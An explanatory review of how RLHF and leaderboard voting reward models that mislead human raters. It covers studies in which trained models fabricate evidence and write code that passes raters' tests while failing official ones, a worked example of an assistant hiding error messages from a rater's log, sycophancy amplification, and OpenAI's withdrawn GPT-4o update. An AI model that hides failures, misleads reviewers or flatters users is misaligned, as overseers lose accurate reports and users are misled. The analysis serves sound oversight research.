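| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. Not all of their extra mistakes were false acceptances. If correctness stayed the same, let a be the rise in the share of answers that raters wrongly accepted, and b the rise in the share they wrongly rejected. Then

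$$a + b = 15.6, \qquad a - b = 6.0$$

so a is 10.8 points and b is 4.8. Almost a third of the extra mistakes were correct answers that raters turned down. In the other two runs, the same calculation attributes practically the whole increase to wrong answers that raters accepted.

Inattention doesn't explain the change. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes before and after the model's training. Students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the run, so a few gullible people didn't produce the result. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming (p = .049), which had only ten raters.

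Raters on the reading task also accepted more wrong answers with full confidence. The students' confidence is harder to interpret because of how Wen and colleagues paid them. A student who was purely guessing would have earned an average of $5 by claiming certainty ($9 if right, $1 if wrong), an average of $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by admitting to being unsure. The researchers wanted to discourage the "unsure" option, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

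Models trained directly on true correctness, as a control, gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. The flaws in the training reward therefore seem to matter more than reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers changed

Before RLHF, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. It might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. After training, it argued more consistently for its wrong answers. It still invented evidence, but more plausibly, and it picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong choice. Its faulty causal reasoning also became subtler.

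One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model supported the wrong answer with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including dollar amounts. A rater agreed because the "statement and statistics" pointed to that answer.

After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder for students to catch with their usual checks. Before training, these programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of a student's tests, although training had not included those tests. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the program from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests.

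The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions (short, separately named pieces of code). Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues then tried an automatic check that looks for signs of a bad answer in the model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

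### Reward models that never received the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

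The language model also lacked most of the passage, because the code cut each story to about 482 tokens during RLHF, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. In their own runs of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Since the model often couldn't find the right answer and its reward didn't depend on finding it, training could teach it little except how to argue.

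Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, though their appendix describes a rise from 36% to 70%. When they restored the shortened stories and kept the other changes, correctness stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost improvement, but the choice of model or prompt also affected the original result.

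They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers in the corrected version were more convincing. A model can become more accurate while its mistakes become harder to spot. Suppose the false acceptance rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2% as correctness rose from 49% to 72%. Raters would then wrongly accept about 20% of all answers, down from 24%. Users would be better off overall, but anyone checking a wrong answer would be more likely to miss the error.

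*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a response from Wen and colleagues. They say that shortening text is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. They left the passage out of the reward model's input to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source.

The defence has some merit, because real raters often can't check a long source. But the raters in this study had the passage and could at least search it. The original paper also presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention that the reward models lacked the text. The human results still hold, because people who had the passage did accept more wrong answers. These results show what can happen when the training reward carries almost no information about whether an answer is correct, but they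 are much weaker evidence about a developer whose reward model can detect some of the errors.

The programming result is less affected. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code truncated roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They didn't rerun this task, but said they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect.

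The experiment's main weakness is that its training reward contained no human judgments. The reward did resemble them, since passing the two easiest tests correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But the experiment rewarded programs for passing simple tests, then gave them to people who relied on simple tests. The result probably applies wherever developers train on the same shallow checks that reviewers later use. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who check differently or have more than ten minutes.

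*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern, although it did not measure false acceptance. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received a perfect rating. On a test called Marketplace, the same training greatly increased unverified claims, weasel words, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Nobody seems to have repeated Wen and colleagues' human study with a recent model, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

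### When raters see only part of the work

Even an attentive rater can reward the wrong behaviour if they don't see some of the evidence. For instance, a person who asks ChatGPT to search the web usually rates the answer without reading the pages it used. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what RLHF teaches a model under these conditions.

They assume that a rater forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers whichever outcome seems better given that belief. Training then favours behaviour that looks best to the rater. For any way of behaving π,

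$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)$$

where J is its true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as the rater estimates it. E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates results, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them.

If RLHF selects behaviour that looks better than the best available behaviour but is actually worse, the equation requires E⁺ (overestimation) to be higher or E⁻ (underestimation) to be lower. Lang and colleagues call the first change deceptive inflation, in which a model looks better because the rater overestimates it more. They call the second overjustification, in which a model gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less. They prove that at least one must occur whenever training goes wrong in this way, provided each outcome always looks the same to the rater.

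In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on Nvidia's chips. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can add a command that hides error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace there. Installing only the drivers scores 1 point, and installing both scores 11. If CUDA fails, the total is −4 when the failure is visible and −5 when it is hidden, because the rater would rather know about the failure.

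Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the assistant is equally likely to have never tried installing it or to have hidden a failure. The rater therefore values that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
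| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Showing errors is best, but RLHF selects hiding them. The rater is already quite suspicious in this example, and hiding still pays because a silent log looks better than a visible failure. If the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability s, a silent log is worth 1 − 6s to the rater, and hiding pays as long as

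$$1 - 6s > -4, \qquad s < \tfrac{5}{6}$$

A rater would have to be more than 83% sure that silence means failure before the assistant learned to report its errors.

More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so trying to install it openly is worth −2.5 on average and the assistant should stop. A rater who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. Training then selects the open attempt even though it will probably fail, since it proves to the rater that the assistant isn't hiding anything. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant shows that it has done the work by printing long logs that the rater doesn't want.

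Lang and colleagues confirmed these choices in small simulations with an artificial rater. Their argument depends on the rater remaining mistaken about how the assistant behaves. A rater who knew that the assistant always tried CUDA and always hid failures would correctly read a silent log as a failure. In the first example, that rater would value hiding errors at 3, less than the 3.5 for showing them. Raters who see isolated answers from changing models have little chance to learn how each model tends to behave.

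The researchers also tried including the rater's beliefs in the training procedure. The assistant then behaved optimally in three of four test cases, all except the one in the table. In that case, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the rater's choices don't reveal how much they value each of the two.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* similarly adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater can judge, and reports that the resulting reward models give more weight to factuality. Both methods need a good estimate of what raters know or believe, which developers rarely have.

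### When training enlarges a bias

Wrong labels that shift a reward only slightly can still have a large effect on the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which this happens. It studies sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics covers any unwanted kind of answer.

If the last stage of RLHF fully succeeds, the trained model gives each answer with probability

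$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, r is the reward and τ is the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Let p be the share of unwanted answers before training. The share then changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{unwanted}} - m_{\text{other}})}{Z}$$

Here each m is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over one kind of answer, and Z is the average over all answers. Unwanted answers become more common exactly when their average is higher than Z. If the model never gave such answers before training, p is zero and their share stays at zero.

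In the earlier example, a confident wrong answer won 56% of labels and a reward lead of about 0.24. If the model gave that answer 20% of the time before this stage, training raises its share to 24% with τ at 1, 45% with τ at 0.2, and 73% with τ at 0.1. When the penalty is weak (low τ), a slight preference among raters can make the wrong answer the model's usual one.

With a strong penalty, whether training raises or lowers the share of wrong answers depends on whether right or wrong answers have the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, a few extreme scores can determine the direction. Suppose correct answers all score 1, while 99% of wrong answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. If 20% of answers were wrong before training, training with a penalty strength τ of 1 cuts that share to about 10%. Training with τ at 0.2 raises it to about 98%, and nearly all of those wrong answers are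 of the rare high-scoring type. A developer who tested only the strong penalty would conclude that the reward was safe.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the labels. They look at pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that raters choose agreement:

$$B = \text{average of } \log\frac{P(\text{agreement wins})}{P(\text{correction wins})}$$

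If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when B is positive. B is an average of log-odds, so lopsided preferences affect it more than they would affect a count of wins. For example, raters might compare one correction with ten agreeing answers, and choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. Agreement would win 54% of all labels, but B would be about −0.09, so correction would still get the higher average reward.

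Careless labelling can reverse that result. If 20% of labels flip at random, the nine mild preferences shrink to 56% and the clear verdict changes from 1% to 20.6%. B becomes about +0.08, and light training now makes agreement more common. The flips don't change which answer wins any pair, but they weaken the one strong verdict that had kept the average in favour of correction. The example depends on a particular mix of preferences, so it doesn't show that carelessness usually has this effect.

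Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

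As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on questions where the reward models favoured it and less common on the rest. The formula largely guarantees this, so how often the reward models favoured agreement is more informative. However, these answers were written under instructions to agree or to correct, and a model's spontaneous answers might score differently. A model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before it.

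Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. That requires a reliable way to detect such answers, and they haven't tested the penalty in training. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as chatbot users do when they rate replies, because the raters may share the mistake in the question.

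### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy down. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

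The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. A fault that users enjoy can raise both the training reward and the score on a test of user approval, so such a test is unlikely to catch it.

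The episode is evidence that approval can make a widely used model worse, but it reveals little about missed factual errors. Most of the behaviour OpenAI describes concerns emotional support and advice. The company didn't publish an error rate for the update or say how often users approved false statements. A thumbs-up may mean that a user checked an answer, believed it without checking or liked its tone.

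OpenAI also didn't report an experiment that separated the thumbs data from the other changes, so how much it contributed is unknown. The ratings came from ordinary users, who have different aims from raters paid to look for mistakes. To find out whether the update led users to miss more errors, OpenAI could have fact-checked random samples of answers from both versions and compared how often users gave the false ones a thumbs-up.

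## Careless votes and leaderboard scores

Public leaderboards also rank models by ordinary users' approval. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. According to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, Arena had 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors by June 2026. The company sells evaluation services alongside its free rankings.

### How votes become a ranking

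A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. LMArena counts only votes cast before the names appear, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one score for each language model instead of one for each answer. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site and described it in *Chatbot Arena*, put a confidence interval around each score and ranked models by

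$$\text{rank}(m) = 1 + \text{number of models whose whole interval lies above } m\text{'s}$$

If the top five models' intervals all overlap, all five rank first.

Most of Arena's quality checks in 2024 were meant to stop bots. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) lists two bot detectors, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and filters for low-quality and very common prompts. Arena also compared each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Chiang and colleagues tried this test on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" sent a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the 25 abnormal users and one ordinary user. It would be less likely to catch people who type sensible prompts and then vote at random, because careful visitors' votes also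 split about evenly between well-matched models.

Arena has since added corrections to its ranking formula. One adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a similar site backed by the French government. Arena added another in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena estimates both biases and removes them from the scores. But if some people click on the left-hand answer without reading, removing the average bias towards that side doesn't reveal which answer they would have preferred.

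### A test with random votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal tested how much apathetic visitors could distort Arena's rankings. They took a public set of about 55,000 votes, treated its ranking as correct, and replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones. They then checked the new ranks of three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
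| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of votes were random, Llama 2 13B rose five places, Mistral 7B fell five and Llama 2 7B did not move. But Llama 2 13B had fallen two places when 5% were random, so these shifts look more like chance than a steady effect of carelessness. Like random label flips, random votes pull every win rate towards 50% without favouring any model, so with enough votes the order would barely change.

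These models didn't have many votes. The dataset contains 57,477 votes on 64 models, according to *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), and the three models together appear in less than 10% of it. That leaves them with fewer than about 1,900 votes each on average. At that number, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1900}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points}$$

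Replacing a tenth of those votes with coin tosses typically moves the win rate by only about 0.5 percentage points. The uncertainty in the original ranks was therefore larger than the change the experiment introduced. If 64 models had win rates spread evenly between 20% and 80%, neighbours would be about one point apart. Where models are closer together, half a point could move a model several places.

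Zhao and colleagues report one ranking for each percentage, with no range from repeated random draws. They describe sorting models by score alone, so some of the models that changed places might have shared a rank under Arena's confidence intervals. The experiment is good evidence that middle ranks in a small dataset change easily, but much weaker evidence that careless voting is the main reason. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows what share of real votes is careless, and the 55,000 votes they treated as correct presumably included some careless ones.

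Arena can also make up for random votes by collecting more votes overall. If 10% of votes are random, it needs about 1.23 times as many (1/0.9²) for the same precision.

The top of a leaderboard can be even more fragile than the middle. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the most influential votes and found that removing 0.003% of all votes, or about two in a dataset of 57,000, could change Arena's top model. This worst-case result shows that the leaders were almost tied. Random carelessness would rarely affect exactly those votes.

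Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test, were much more robust, and suggest this is because of its expert raters and carefully written prompts. The number of models may also matter, since MT-bench's human ratings cover only six. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared rankings based on experts' labels with rankings based on crowd workers' labels. On MultiPref, both groups ranked six models in the same order, even though they chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the comparisons on which each group was unanimous. From the size of the shifts in win rates, Jha estimated that switching groups would have a 28% chance of changing at least one model's rank with six evenly spaced models, an 86% chance with ten and a more than 99.9% chance with twenty.

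### Why careless votes are hard to filter out

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well careful people agree. They recruited four computer science undergraduates keenly interested in language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The questions were open-ended, such as how to improve the education system, and the students judged the answers on thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style.

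The researchers measured agreement on each of these five qualities, for each of four pairs of models, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The 20 results ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, and 15 were below 0.10. The students agreed little more often than they would have by chance, even when one model was much stronger than the other. The study was small, and rating separate qualities differs from voting for the better answer. But the students had clearer instructions and more time than Arena's visitors, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement.

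If conscientious people agree this little, removing everyone who disagrees with the majority would remove many of them along with the careless voters. Arena's text leaderboard usually has no majority to compare with, because only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the two answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the overall ranking of models implied by each person's votes, since people who disagree about single answers may still agree about which models are better. That works only for people who vote often, and by January 2024 Arena had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

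A site can add attention checks instead. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day vote, held online and at a conference on language models, that included some comparisons in which one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. A conference crowd is probably more attentive than the general public. Attention checks also can't identify voters who believe a plausible falsehood.

Some people may also vote dishonestly to help or harm a particular model, which is a separate problem from carelessness.

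### Rechecking visitors' votes

Several teams have asked experts to recheck votes on Arena or similar sites. *BigCodeArena* (2025) covers code that visitors can run, *Search Arena* (2025) models that search the web, and *SciArena* (2025) questions about scientific literature. Surge AI, a company that sells ratings by paid workers, rechecked votes on Arena itself.

| Site | Votes rechecked | Result |
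|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 160 | Two experts agreed with 73% to 83% |
| BigCodeArena | 470 | Two experts agreed with 80% and 86% |
| Search Arena | 100 | Experts agreed with 68%, leaving out ties |
| SciArena | 133 | 9% wrong, 17% debatable |
| Arena, by Surge AI | 500 | Surge AI disagreed with 52% |

A visitor who disagrees with an expert isn't always wrong. BigCodeArena's two experts agreed with each other 83% of the time, about as often as they agreed with visitors. But in the Chatbot Arena check, where the experts were graduate students who spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up facts, the experts agreed with each other somewhat more often than with visitors. Chiang and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

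Those errors shrank the stronger model's lead. Visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B 81.2% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time. Visitors preferred it to GPT-3.5 Turbo 76.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% and 89.4% for the experts. If random voting were the only cause, about 18% of votes in the first matchup and 27% in the second would have to be random. But visitors could have produced the same result by reading both answers and missing errors in the weaker model's. The samples are also too small for precise estimates.

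Surge AI doesn't explain how it arrived at its much harsher figure of 52% disagreement. If its reviewers simply chose between two answers, Arena's visitors did slightly worse than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the other checks. If ties counted as disagreement, the figure would be hard to interpret. Still, one of the company's two examples shows a clearly mistaken vote. The winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area.

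Surge AI has a commercial reason to find fault with unpaid voters, while the teams behind the other four checks assessed votes on their own sites. A recheck of Arena by people with no stake in the result, using a published method and factual questions, would be more informative than any of these five checks.

### How missed errors change an accuracy score

Many evaluations ask raters whether each answer is correct and report the share they accept. Let p be the model's true accuracy, a the share of right answers that raters accept, and f the false acceptance rate. The observed score is

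$$S = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose model A is right 80% of the time, model B is right 70% of the time, and raters accept 95% of the right answers from both. The models' scores then depend on how many wrong answers raters accept from each.

| Model | True accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 86% |
| B, with errors as easy to spot as A's | 70% | 50% | 81.5% |
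| B, with more convincing errors | 70% | 70% | 87.5% |

When raters treat both models alike, the scores are too high but the models are still in the right order. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 4.5 because it is multiplied by a − f. An evaluator would need roughly 3.6 times as many answers to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

B overtakes A if its errors are more convincing than A's and raters accept more than 65% of them, even though B is wrong 50% more often. B's errors might be more convincing because it writes more confidently or makes subtler mistakes. Training on human approval can also make a model's errors harder to catch.

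Random guessing wouldn't cause the reversal. If raters tossed a coin for a fifth of all answers and judged the rest as in the first two rows, A would still score higher than B, at 78.8% to 75.2%.

### Correcting a score

If the evaluator knows a and f, solving the equation for p recovers the true accuracy:

$$p = \frac{S - f}{a - f}$$

Experts can estimate how often raters accept each model's right and wrong answers by verifying a random sample of those answers. When model B's errors are convincing, its corrected score is (0.875 − 0.7)/(0.95 − 0.7), or 70%.

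The evaluator has to use rates from the model being scored. Using A's false acceptance rate for B would give a corrected score of (0.875 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5), or 83%. That is above A's true accuracy, and it is farther from B's true accuracy than B's observed score was from A's true accuracy.

The formula is also sensitive to small estimation errors when a and f are close. If the evaluator estimated B's false acceptance rate at 65% instead of 70%, the corrected accuracy would be 75%. If the evaluator estimated the rate at 75%, the corrected accuracy would be 62.5%. With 50 wrong answers in the verified sample, the standard error of f is about 6.5 percentage points, and finding 50 wrong answers from B means checking about 167 answers. If raters accept right and wrong answers equally often, a − f is zero and no correction is possible.

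A steadier method is to verify random samples of the accepted and rejected answers separately:

$$p = S \times (\text{share of accepted answers that are right}) + (1-S) \times (\text{share of rejected answers that are right})$$

For B, 76% of accepted answers and 28% of rejected ones are right, so the result is 0.875 × 0.76 + 0.125 × 0.28, again 70%. This version doesn't divide by a small number, and it still works if raters accept everything, although all the information then comes from the experts.

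Both methods fail if the experts miss the same kinds of errors as the raters. Raters wrongly accept 21% of all of B's answers. If the experts also accept a third of those wrong answers, they'll put B's accuracy at 77%.

Raters' standards also change, so an old sample of votes may no longer reflect them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes on unchanged models. In the 14 model pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among repeat voters, so the change didn't come only from new visitors.

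When visitors chose a winner, the stronger model's share of the votes showed no trend in 2024. Growing inattention would have pushed that share towards one half, so voters seem to have become harder to please rather than more careless. Comparisons between models were therefore more stable over time than judgments of whether an answer was good enough. An evaluator who asks whether answers are acceptable would need to check a new sample in each period.

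### Automatic judges that learn from votes

Developers often check AI judges by how well they reproduce human verdicts. Zhao and colleagues name four popular automatic tests (AlpacaEval, WildBench, MixEval and Arena-Hard) whose makers cite a high correlation with Arena's rankings as evidence that the tests work.

This kind of test can reward a judge for copying human mistakes. If visitors pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with only 80% of their votes, while a judge that had learned all their mistakes would agree with 100%.

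Arena has built a judge of this kind, AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of votes to give new models a provisional score within an hour. For models released after the training data ended, AutoEval's ranking correlated with the ranking from live votes at more than 0.98. This is strong evidence that AutoEval can substitute for visitors' votes, but it doesn't show that AutoEval or the visitors can detect false statements, because the same kind of votes both trained and tested the reward model. Arena also reports that the reward model predicts votes 8% to 10% more accurately than leading language models do, but some of that advantage could come from reproducing visitors' errors.

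The choice of human raters also affects how good an AI judge appears. Jha tested three AI judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowd workers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A company could therefore report a higher agreement rate just by hiring different raters. Jha suggests the judges may have learned crowd workers' tastes during training, but didn't test this. The result doesn't prove that the experts were right, since two experts given the same pair disagreed half the time.

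Checking facts separately avoids some of this circularity. In July 2026 Arena also introduced an optional ranking that weights factual accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. AI agents split answers into claims, look them up on the web and estimate the probability that each is true. In about 130,000 comparisons of text answers, they found an average of five claims per answer and rated 87% of the claims true. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.87⁵). Errors probably cluster in fewer answers, but voters would still see them often.

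Models' factual accuracy was only weakly related to their popularity with voters, and most of the top models lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. Some loss is expected, because models that lead on one measure rarely lead on another. The weak relationship is better evidence of careless voting, although voters also care about things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as usefulness. For example, a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but may not be useful.

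The new ranking still depends on people, because Arena adjusts its agents' probabilities to fit a set of claims with verified human labels. If the labellers accepted a plausible falsehood, the adjustment treats it as true.
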